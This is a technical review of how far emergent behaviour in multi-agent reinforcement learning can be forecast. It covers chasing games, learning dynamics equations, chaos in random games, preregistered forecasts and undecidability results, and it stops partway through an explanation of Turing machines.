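# Predicting emergent behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what training and simulation can and cannot reveal

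## Multi-agent learning and what it means to predict it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several artificial agents by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers use it to build players for competitive games and teams for cooperative ones, to study social dilemmas, and to model markets in which software sets the prices. The agents often learn behaviour that nobody programmed, as when simulated hide-and-seek players learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. Anyone who wants to use such agents would like to know beforehand what they will do, but how far this is possible depends on which feature of their behaviour one tries to predict and what one accepts as a prediction.

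### From one learner to several

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Nobody tells the agent which action was right; it has to find actions that pay by trying them. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes, and learning means changing the policy so that total reward goes up. The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects it after every step:

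$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) reports that, under suitable settings, these estimates provably converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof assumes that the environment stays the same.

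The standard model for several agents is the *Markov game*. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that depend on the actions of all $N$ agents. Mathematical work often considers only policies that depend on the current state and the step number, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. In many tasks, though, an agent sees only part of the state, so *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lets each policy depend on its agent's observation history. A popular training method is *self-play*, in which an agent plays with or against current or past copies of itself.

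Suppose now that agent $i$ treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. The transition probabilities that it experiences are then an average over whatever the others currently tend to do:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ is the joint policy of all agents except $i$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same kind of averaging to a single agent's own actions. The rules of the game, $P$, are fixed, but $\pi_{-i}$ changes whenever another agent learns, and $P_i$ changes with it.

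For example, suppose a predator and a prey stand at a fork, and each goes left or right. If they take the same branch, the predator catches the prey; otherwise the prey escapes. If the prey goes left half of the time, the predator's chance of a catch when it goes left is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. Then the prey updates its policy and goes left only 20% of the time. For the predator, going left now succeeds with probability 0.2, and going right succeeds with probability 0.8. A predator that always goes left would catch the prey less than half as often as before, even though its own policy hasn't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the environment stay the same.

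The problem each learner faces keeps changing because the other learners keep changing, which is called *non-stationarity*. If the prey stopped learning, the predator would again face an ordinary single-agent problem, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. While both learn, the convergence proof for Q-learning does not apply. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe the standard methods as retrospective because they improve a policy using past data, although the other agents have since changed. An agent could try to predict the others instead, but they may be predicting it too, which creates a regress with no obvious end.

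At the fork, the predator will learn to go right more often, after which the prey does better by going left, and so on. This pressure to change disappears only when both go left exactly half of the time, because neither can then do better by changing its own policy alone. A set of strategies with that property is a *Nash equilibrium*, game theory's classical answer to how rational players will behave. Two learners may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists.

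### Emergence, and surprise to whom

*Emergent behaviour* here means a pattern of joint behaviour that arises from the agents' interaction and that nobody programmed or directly rewarded. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the philosophical definition most useful for questions of prediction. It applies to a system made of small parts that change according to a rule, called the "microdynamic". A large-scale property of the system is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

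Bedau's main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly. The rule is simple, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the pattern will grow forever is to run the game. After 1,103 steps, it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

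A training run fits this scheme quite well. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are the microdynamic. The external conditions are the initial policies and the random draws, which the program generates from a single number, the *seed*. Anyone with all of these can "predict" the run by running it, though Bedau grants that some people would refuse to call that a prediction. Ideally, a prediction would take less computation than the full run.

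His account allows for that. One can accurately measure how often a glider (a small pattern that travels across the grid) soon appears in the Game of Life by running it from many random starting patterns, and state that frequency as a law. Finding out whether a particular pattern will produce a glider may still require a simulation.

Bedau concedes that he has no proof that the fate of the R pentomino is underivable without simulation, only that nobody has found a shortcut. He means the definition to describe the system, not the limits of the person studying it, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate. Critics such as Wilson reply that underivability can only be a fact about knowledge, an objection reported in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*. The dispute matters less for forecasting, because a forecaster has to work with the shortcuts that people actually know.

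Others bring the observer in from the start. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable to a given observer. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the product that appears at time $T$, after having seen everything up to time $t$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

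$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that something harder to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if a longer history always helps, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t < t' < T$. Their example is a machine that designs aircraft. To a mouse the designs are new, but the mouse cannot learn from them. To a student of engineering they are new and instructive. An alien with vast knowledge of flight would understand them all and find none of them new. A television showing random noise fails for a different reason: once the observer has learned that the picture is uniform noise, there is nothing further to discover.

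On this view, novelty is relative to an observer, so the claim that nobody could have foreseen a strategy is incomplete unless we specify who the observer was, what model they used and how much they had already seen. Novelty also depends on how prediction error is measured. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program trained partly by self-play, as open-ended for human players because people learn from its moves and improve, yet further training produces policies that beat them again. Predicting whether the program would get stronger would have been much easier than predicting its moves.

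### Four things one might predict

The chasing game in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) illustrates the differences. Two predators chase two prey on a small grid with obstacles. At each step, every agent moves in one direction or stays put. Some settings let one side move two cells at a time, and some limit the agents' stamina. A predator gains 100 points when it lands on a prey and loses 5 points per step, and a captured prey loses 100. An episode ends after two captures or 200 steps.

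The coarsest target is *average performance*, measured here by the number of steps trained predators need. The 5×5 grid has about 280,000 possible states, and with five actions in each, the number of deterministic policies for one predator has roughly 196,000 digits. Most differences between these policies disappear in the average, but the average can still be hard to predict. Atif and Atif compared independent learners, each with its own table of Q-values, with teams that learn one table over their joint actions. On a larger 8×8 grid, the result depended on how the program broke ties between equally rated actions. The independent learners had shorter episodes in five of six settings when they took the first action on the list, but the joint-table teams had shorter episodes in five of six when both methods broke ties at random.

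The next thing to predict is the *regime*, the broad type of outcome (whether learning settles at a point, cycles, or wanders irregularly, which mathematicians call chaos). The fork game has the structure of Matching Pennies. When Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of deep Q-learners on that game in *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the learners traced an approximate cycle. The same kind of learners settled down in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Average performance is not enough to identify the regime, since two learners may cycle while the catch rate stays around one half. A flat performance curve doesn't establish an equilibrium either. In the chasing game, capture times had levelled off in almost every setting. Yet when Atif and Atif froze the independent predators and trained new prey against them, the new prey on the small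 grid with unlimited stamina survived 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the old ones. The old prey could have gained by changing their policies, so the pair was not at a Nash equilibrium.

A finer target is the class of strategy, such as whether the predators hunt as a team or individually. Sometimes the rules give a strong hint. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a game in which three predators chase a single prey whose top speed is 25% higher than theirs and whose acceleration is 33% greater. A lone predator has very little chance, so a person could guess before any training that successful predators will have to combine somehow. In the game of Atif and Atif, one predator can make a capture alone, so the rules give no such hint. Even the trained behaviour is hard to classify there, because two predators that each run at the nearest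 prey would produce the same results as those observed on the small grid. Both trained predators were close to the captured prey more often than random predators would be in 20 of 24 combinations of method and setting, which could suggest teamwork. However, they flanked the prey less than random predators in 21 of the 24, and the pair caught more than its members' separate skills would explain in only two.

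The most detailed thing to predict is the particular strategy that agents will learn. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), three pursuers often learned to split into two groups, push the target against a wall and then block its two ways out. Eight pursuers more commonly moved as a circle and ambushed the target. These descriptions come from watching trained agents. A forecast would have had to specify each tactic, and the number of pursuers it applied to, before training began. A correct forecast of this kind would also provide the coarser ones, because someone who knows the exact policies can work out the capture time, but not the other way round.

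### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast must be made before the run it predicts, but researchers can easily break this rule without noticing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes the habit of "hypothesizing after results are known" and proposes the remedy psychology adopted after many of its findings failed to replicate, which is for researchers to publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. The paper addresses experiments on language-model agents, where another trial takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested for one well-known bias under 2,430 defensible combinations of model, prompt and analysis, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher who tried many combinations and reported only one could have "confirmed" almost any claim about the bias. Training runs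 in small simulated games are also quick and inexpensive, so researchers face a similar temptation to try many and report the one that fits their hypothesis.

The forecaster also needs to test the forecast on cases that weren't used to make it. In the chasing game, rerunning a setting with the same seed reproduces the result exactly, so a forecast for a seed already run in that setting only repeats a known result. New seeds test whether the claim holds under different random draws. New settings, such as a larger grid or faster prey, are a harder test.

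Finally, the forecast should beat a simple baseline. For a claim about coordination, a sensible baseline is random predators against the same trained prey, since random predators also sometimes end up on opposite sides of a prey. For a claim about a learning curve, it might be "the last value will persist". The spread between seeds limits how precise a forecast can usefully be. For example, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which studies the training of single language models rather than MARL, reports that final losses in one controlled set of runs differing only in the seed had a standard deviation of 0.006 nats (the unit of the loss). On 129 later runs, the best smooth curve fitted in hindsight scored 0.90, while the best actual forecaster scored 0.76.

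That gap is one measure of the difference between explaining a run and forecasting it. An explanation can use everything that happened, including facts that nobody thought to measure beforehand. Rudd-Jones and colleagues call their analysis of where learners end up a post-hoc diagnostic because it needs the recorded training run as input. Such a diagnosis can suggest a forecast for other runs, but somebody then has to test that forecast.

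Explanations that sound convincing sometimes fail that test. An early draft of *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), a single-agent study, attributed certain training failures to a collapse of the agents' exploration noise late in training. If this explanation was right, agents would keep the solution when the noise was held constant. The researchers fixed the rules for judging that prediction, then ran new agents with constant noise, and none of them kept the solution.

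Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, had a similar experience with groups of 32 agents, each controlled by a large language model. From 31,824 queries to single agents, he calculated that a group could no longer get stuck on a wrong answer once its members read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. He registered this number and then ran 1,414 group discussions. The correct side won fewer than half of them from every starting point, including those where 75% of the agents began with the right answer. He then found that the wording of each claim had tilted the agents' answers before they read any messages. When he added each claim's tilt to the same equations, they reproduced the results. This explains the failure well, but the stronger evidence for his method is that on a second model the tipping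 points appeared where he had computed them.

### Forecasts that MARL researchers fixed in advance

Registered forecasts are still unusual in MARL, but at least two studies from 2026 contain them. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) simulated sellers whose prices were set by a Q-learning module. Some sellers faced the same rival for the whole run, while others were randomly paired again after every episode. Before the first confirmatory run, they deposited their hypotheses, their statistics and a frozen copy of the code in a public registry. Their main forecast was that keeping the same rival would raise profits, averaged over training. Profits were higher with the same rival in all twenty paired runs, and the estimated increase was 0.27 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35) on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

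They also forecast that lasting pairs would learn to punish price cuts more, which is a prediction about a class of strategy rather than an average. The result was inconclusive, and they estimated that the test had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect they cared about. Later, after seeing most of the data, they chose a candidate mechanism and committed to predictions from it before doing the runs or analyses that would test them. About half of these predictions got the direction right. The success with profits is solid, though they had forecast only that profits would rise, not by how much.

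In the other study, of the chasing game, Atif and Atif wrote down twelve time-stamped predictions and the rules for scoring them before computing any measure of coordination on the trained agents. This is weaker than predicting before training, but it stopped them from fitting their expectations to the coordination results. They report eleven verdicts: three predictions supported, one partly supported, two not supported and five refuted. The tally is a little harsh, because two predictions could not both be right, and one refutation was narrow and turned into support when the agents stopped making occasional random moves. Even so, Atif and Atif had expected predators to coordinate more when the prey was faster and when stamina was short, and they found the opposite in both cases. Two of the three supported predictions were only that some factor would make a difference, so just one prediction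 about the direction of an effect held in full.

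## Theory: calculating where learning will settle

For simple learning rules, researchers can sometimes forecast more than the direction of an effect. They replace the learners with equations that describe how the learners' policies change on average. If they can work out where the solutions of those equations end up, they have a forecast before running any simulations.

### From a learning rule to an equation

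Suppose an agent keeps a running total $Q_i$ of what each action $i$ has earned, or would have earned, against the opponents it has met. It then chooses action $i$ with probability

$$x_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}}$$

so that actions with higher totals come up more often, and the number $\beta$ sets how strongly the totals count. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, showed how to turn such learners into an equation. They assume that the agents play many rounds between one change of policy and the next. Luck then averages out, and the total for action $i$ grows at a rate equal to its average payoff $r_i$. Taking the logarithm of the formula above and differentiating with respect to time gives

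$$\dot{x}_i = \beta\, x_i \,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j x_j r_j$$

This is the *replicator equation* from evolutionary game theory. The left side is the rate at which the probability of action $i$ changes. On the right, $r_i$ is the action's payoff against what the other players currently do, and $\bar r$ is the average payoff of the agent's policy, so an action becomes more likely when its payoff exceeds that average. The factor $x_i$ makes the change proportional to how often the agent already uses the action, so an action with probability zero stays at zero, however high its payoff. Each player has an equation like this, and one has to solve them together because $r_i$ depends on the other players' policies.

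The same equation describes other learners. Börgers and Sarin had earlier derived it from Cross learning, one of the most basic reinforcement learning rules, as Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018) note in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*.

A *stag hunt* shows what the equation can do. Members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each hunts either stag or hare. Two stag hunters get 4 each, a stag hunter whose partner goes after hare gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 3. If a share $x$ of the population hunts stag, stag pays $4x$ on average and the population as a whole earns $4x^2 + 3(1-x)$. The difference between the two is $(1-x)(4x-3)$. With $\beta = 1$, the replicator equation becomes

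$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(4x-3)$$

The share stops changing at 0, 0.75 and 1. All three are Nash equilibria, so the equilibrium concept alone doesn't determine which one the hunters will reach. That depends on the sign of $\dot x$. Below 0.75 it is negative and stag hunting dies out, even if 74% of the population hunts stag at the start. Above 0.75 it is positive, so a population that starts at 76% ends up all stag hunters. Close to the tipping point the change is slow at first, but the distance from 0.75 grows about tenfold every three units of time. Forecasting the final outcome therefore only requires measuring the starting share well enough to know which side of 0.75 it is on.

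### Adding memory loss

Real learners rarely give an old payoff the same weight as a recent one. *Experience-weighted attraction* learning, a model that the economists Camerer and Ho developed to describe how people learn in repeated games, allows for forgetting. The full model has several parameters, but Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, use a version with two. The agent updates its score for each action, which they call the action's attraction, by

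$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + r_i(t)$$

and chooses actions with the same formula as before. The first parameter, $\alpha$, is the *memory loss*. At $\alpha = 1$ only the latest payoffs count, and at $\alpha = 0$ the agent remembers everything equally, which leads back to the replicator equation. At $\alpha = 0.01$ a payoff loses half of its weight after about 69 updates. The second parameter, $\beta$, is the *intensity of choice*. When one action's score is 2 points above another's, the agent chooses it 7.4 times as often at $\beta = 1$, but only 1.2 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$.

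Sato and Crutchfield's derivation includes forgetting, which adds one term to the equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\Big[\beta\,(r_i - \bar r) + \alpha \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{x_j}{x_i}\Big]$$

The new term is positive for actions that the agent rarely uses and negative for those it uses often, so forgetting pulls the policy back towards choosing at random. The point where learning settles depends on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, because multiplying both parameters by the same number only changes the speed.

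In the stag hunt, a ratio of 0.1 moves the tipping point from 0.75 to about 0.78. The population that started with 76% stag hunters now ends up hunting hare, and a forecast that ignored this small amount of forgetting would wrongly predict stag. At a ratio of 1 there is no tipping point, and every population settles with about 6% of its members hunting stag, wherever it started. This makes the outcome easier to forecast, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because any hunter would earn more by always hunting hare.

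Learning doesn't have to settle, even in small games. Sato and Crutchfield studied two players learning rock-scissors-paper, with a win worth 1, a loss worth −1, and a different tie reward for each player. At the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Sato and Crutchfield set the memory loss to 0.01 and the first player's tie reward to 0.5, then varied the second player's tie reward between −1 and 1. When the second player's tie reward was 0.025, the policies followed a repeating loop, and when it was −0.365, they changed chaotically. Chaos appeared over a significant part of the range, even though the equations contain no randomness.

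With two actions per player, one can list all the possibilities. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) does this for experience-weighted attraction and finds that, when players adapt quickly, the outcome depends on the type of game. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which can be solved by eliminating inferior actions, learning goes to a single point close to the Nash equilibrium. Coordination games, such as the stag hunt, have several stable points where learning can settle. In games like Matching Pennies, learning often cycles or shows a mild form of chaos.

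### How far ahead one can forecast a chaotic path

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the standard definition of the largest exponent,

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\|\delta_0\| \to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\|\delta(t)\|}{\|\delta_0\|}$$

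where $\delta_0$ is a small difference between two starting states and $\delta(t)$ is the difference at time $t$. A negative exponent means that the two paths come together, and a positive one means that they separate. For learning agents the state consists of their policies, and *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to estimate the exponent from recorded training runs.

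The exponent also tells a forecaster how long a forecast will last. If the initial error is $\delta_0$ and grows as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, it reaches the largest error one is willing to tolerate, $\Delta$, at time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Suppose the exponent is 0.1 per step, the forecaster knows the starting policies to within $10^{-6}$, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. The horizon is then $\ln(10^5)/0.1$, or about 115 steps. Each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurement adds only about 69 steps. Training runs often last for many thousands of steps, so better measurement cannot make the path predictable over a run of that length.

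Small differences also grow near the tipping point of the stag hunt, but they stop growing once the population settles, and the final outcome is predictable from almost every starting point. In a chaotic game, the growth never stops permanently. Chaos is still a weaker obstacle than undecidability. It only limits how far ahead we can predict from a starting point known to a given precision, whereas undecidability means that no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

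### Maps of random games

Rock-scissors-paper might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer studied two-player games with random payoffs to find out what is typical. They drew the payoffs once for each game and kept them fixed while the players learned. Each player had 50 actions, so the state of a game consisted of 98 independent probabilities. Besides $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the experiment had one more parameter, the correlation $\Gamma$ between the two players' payoffs. At $\Gamma = -1$ one player wins what the other loses, and at $\Gamma = 0$ their payoffs are unrelated.

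The players usually settled at a fixed point when their memories were short and their payoffs strongly opposed. With long memories and less strongly opposed payoffs, their play cycled or became chaotic. Some of the chaotic paths varied in so many independent directions that they were practically indistinguishable from noise. The probability of a single action could fall as low as $10^{-72}$ between periods of frequent use. Galla and Farmer argue that past play in such games never repeats closely enough for anyone to learn from it. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any algorithm, but they tested only one learning rule.

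Galla and Farmer also calculated the border of the stable region without simulating, using methods from the physics of disordered materials. They averaged over all random payoff tables, let the number of actions go to infinity, assumed that the players' strategies had stopped changing, and then checked whether a small disturbance died out. The result agreed well with the simulations. On this basis, they say that one can predict the regime of a complicated two-player game by working out $\Gamma$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and locating the game on the map. Parameter values that economists had fitted to human players lay near or inside the chaotic region, although most of the experiments behind those values used games with few actions.

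Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the map to any number of players $p$. They wanted a quantity like the Reynolds number, which engineers can roughly estimate to judge whether a flow will be turbulent. When players forget quickly compared with how strongly they react (a large $\alpha/\beta$), learning goes to a single fixed point. When $\alpha/\beta$ is small, the outcome depends on the payoffs. Learning is mostly chaotic for players with opposed interests, though cycles are common near the border with the single-fixed-point region. Players with shared interests usually settle at one of many possible fixed points, as in a stag hunt with many tipping points.

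Adding players makes settling less likely. For unrelated payoffs and very many actions, learning reaches a single stable point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. For opposed payoffs, the border approaches the same value as the number of players grows. Whatever ratio the players have, the unstable region therefore swallows it once there are enough of them. Even zero-sum games are affected. With two players, any memory loss at all is enough to stabilise them, but with three or more it has to exceed a minimum.

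The evidence for many players is mostly mathematical. Ten players with ten actions each would need a table of 100 billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated only two to five players, with 50 actions each for two players and just 4 each for five. The calculated border fitted well for two players. For five, it consistently erred towards instability, so the theory predicted instability in some games that settled. They expected this error with so few actions, and found that the fit for two players improved as they added actions. Chaos was also hard to recognise, because some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. The label "chaotic" therefore often meant only that a run had neither settled nor started to repeat after 500,000 steps.

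A newer calculation avoids the enormous payoff tables. In Chan and Galla (2026), *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, every player has just two actions and plays a separate two-player game with each of the others. If no player has a built-in preference for either action, learning becomes unstable when $\alpha/\beta$ falls below

$$\frac{(1+\Gamma)\,\sigma}{2}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the payoffs. For $\Gamma = -0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$ the threshold is 0.25. Chan and Galla simulated one such game with 100 players at two ratios. At 0.3 all the players settled on choosing each action half of the time, and at 0.1 the same game never came to rest. Over a wider range of parameters, with 20 random games per setting and 40 starts for each game, learning nearly always reached a single point where the theory said that it would. Built-in preferences made the stable region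 larger, because players who strongly favour one action react less to the others.

The number of players doesn't appear in this threshold. Chan and Galla make each pairwise payoff smaller as they add players, so the total influence on each player stays about the same. In the games of Sanders and colleagues, every combination of actions has its own unrelated payoff, so each additional player can change which actions are best for everyone else. The number of players thus seems to matter less than how strongly each player's payoff depends on the others. In both kinds of game, a few numbers are enough to predict the regime, even where the path of learning can't be predicted.

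### Random games and real ones

Results about random games may not carry over to real ones. People design auctions, road networks and board games for a purpose, which may make them easier to learn than a table of random numbers. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2018) compares the situation to ecology. Robert May showed in the 1970s that large ecosystems with random interactions tend to be unstable, yet many real ecosystems have lasted for a long time. Real ecosystems must therefore differ from random ones in some way, and ecologists are still studying how. Pangallo and colleagues treat random games as a similar baseline. If learning does settle more often in real games, researchers will need to find out which properties of those games are responsible.

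They also offer a way to estimate how often learning will fail to settle in a particular game. Two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move, until they reach an equilibrium or enter a loop. The rough estimate is $C/(C+n)$, where $C$ is the number of each player's actions that lie on loops and $n$ is the number of equilibria. A game with one equilibrium and one loop of two actions per player gets an estimate of 2/3.

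Pangallo and colleagues tested the estimate on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, running each game from 100 starting points. They grouped the games by their pattern of loops and stopping points. For each of six learning rules, the estimate accounted for more than 75% of the variation between groups in how often learning failed to settle. It is less reliable for single games, since learning sometimes failed to settle without any loops and sometimes settled despite them. Loops are very common in random games that are competitive and complicated. With ten actions per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no loops.

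Some game structures rule out chaos. In *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, Czechowski and Piliouras (2022) consider connected games in which every player has two actions and a payoff that depends on at most one other player. Some supply chains and some problems of sharing water in a river delta have this form. They prove that a broad family of learning rules, including the replicator equation, may settle or cycle in these games but cannot become chaotic, regardless of the payoffs or the number of players. In real applications, it therefore makes sense to check who affects whom before consulting a map of random games.

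### Averages that survive chaos

The proof of Czechowski and Piliouras applies to learning in continuous time. Learners that take large steps can overshoot, and then chaos is possible even with two actions. Imagine many drivers who choose between two roads every day, where the cost of each road is proportional to the traffic on it. They all use *multiplicative weights*, which is experience-weighted attraction without forgetting. The share $x$ of drivers on the first road changes from one day to the next according to

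$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n}{x_n + (1-x_n)\,e^{a(x_n-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the share at which both roads take equally long, which is the Nash equilibrium, and $a$ increases with the number of drivers and with their learning rate. The traffic settles at $b$ as long as $a$ is below $2/(b(1-b))$, which equals 8 for two identical roads. Above that threshold, drivers react so strongly to yesterday's traffic that they keep overshooting, and for many combinations of $a$ and $b$ the result is chaos. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) proves that large populations remain chaotic under a broad class of schemes in which drivers keep adjusting their learning rate in response to past travel times.

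No one can predict the traffic on a particular day far in the future, but some averages are known exactly. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that the long-run average of $x$ equals $b$ from any start with some drivers on both roads. It follows that the average cost of each road equals its cost at equilibrium, with or without chaos. Averaging quantities that don't change in proportion to $x$ requires knowing how much time the traffic spends at each level, and the paper shows how to describe this in the chaotic cases. For some values of $a$ and $b$, however, the traffic can settle into either of two long-run patterns, depending on where it starts. With $a = 26$ and $b = 0.3868$, for instance, it can end up repeating every four days or every six.

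Forecasts of drivers' costs based on average traffic can also be badly wrong. With two identical roads and $a = 10$, traffic ends up alternating, with about 86% of drivers on the first road one day and 14% the next. Each road's average share is 50%, and its average cost is the same as in equilibrium. Yet the average driver's cost is about 50% higher than in equilibrium, because each day most drivers are on the crowded road.

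### Learners in a changing environment

The games so far have all had a fixed payoff table. Barfuss and colleagues derived equations for Markov games, where the state also changes. In their method, each agent keeps its policy fixed while it collects a batch of experience, then applies the average correction from the whole batch. If the batch is infinitely large, chance no longer affects the update, and the current policies completely determine the next ones.

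They did this for Q-learning and two related methods, SARSA and actor-critic learning. SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available, and actor-critic learning keeps a separate estimate of each state's value. In two small test environments, each with two agents, two actions and two states, they found fixed points, cycles and chaos. The forecaster needs the full table of rewards and transition probabilities for this calculation, although the agents don't.

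As the number of agents grows, following each one separately soon becomes impossible. Geng, Barfuss and Chen instead follow the distribution of Q-values over the whole population in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* (2026), which extends the theory to networks. Each agent plays with its neighbours, and every pair of neighbours has its own state. To keep the equations manageable, they assume that a neighbour's other neighbours resemble direct neighbours, and they use the fact that states change much faster than Q-values at low learning rates. How the error of such approximations depends on the number of agents is a separate problem.

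Geng and colleagues tested the equations on 100 agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with a rich state and a poor one. An agent that cooperated lost 0.5 and gave its partner 5 in the rich state but only 1.2 in the poor state. The next state was rich with probability 0.8 if both agents cooperated and 0.3 otherwise. Defecting always earned a higher reward in the current round, yet the equations predicted full cooperation in both states, and the simulations, averaged over 10 runs, agreed. When the benefit was set to 1.2 in both states, cooperation did not emerge. In this test, the equations correctly predicted the regime, the type of behaviour and how fast it would spread. They were accurate for learning rates below about 0.001.

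### What the equations leave out

Real agents explore at random and learn from limited samples, and most of these equations keep only the average effect. Near a tipping point, the randomness they leave out can decide the outcome. Suppose the share of stag hunters in a population starts at 0.76, just above the tipping point at 0.75. A stag hunter who estimates that share from 100 encounters will typically be off by about 0.04, four times the distance to the tipping point, so the population could easily settle on either outcome.

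The effect of noise is less clear away from tipping points. Galla and Farmer tried their learning rule with and without noise, and Sanders and colleagues report that the differences were not dramatic. But Barfuss and colleagues cite earlier studies in which noise substantially changed the long-run behaviour, for example by sustaining oscillations. The learning rate probably explains part of the disagreement. In the equations of Geng and colleagues, the systematic part of learning shrinks in proportion to the learning rate and the random part shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so slow learners follow the average path more closely.

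Neural networks fit the theory less well, because the equations assume that an agent can change its behaviour in one state without affecting the others. In a neural network the same weights produce the policy in every state, so learning in one state alters behaviour in others. The theory also needs payoffs or transition probabilities that someone can write down. Even in the small chasing game of Atif and Atif, a payoff table with one row for each predator policy would be far too large for that.

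In Matching Pennies and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the deep Q-learners of Rudd-Jones and colleagues behaved as expected from the classification by Pangallo and colleagues. It is encouraging that the forecast held for neural networks, but these are two of the simplest games, so the agreement is only weak evidence that it would hold for pursuit on a grid.

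## Theory: proofs that some outcomes cannot be predicted

No general method can answer every question about where learning leads, even with the full payoff table, a simple learning rule, exact knowledge of the starting policies and unlimited computing power. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved that in some games no procedure can always tell whether players following the replicator equation will ever reach a given set of strategies. They proved this by constructing a game in which learning carries out the steps of a computer program.

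### Turing machines and the halting problem

A *Turing machine* is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At every step it reads the symbol in one cell. A fixed table then determines which symbol to write there, which state to enter, and whether to move one cell left, one cell right or not at all. The machine stops if it enters a special halting state. Turing machines can run any program that an ordinary computer can. A *universal* machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape.

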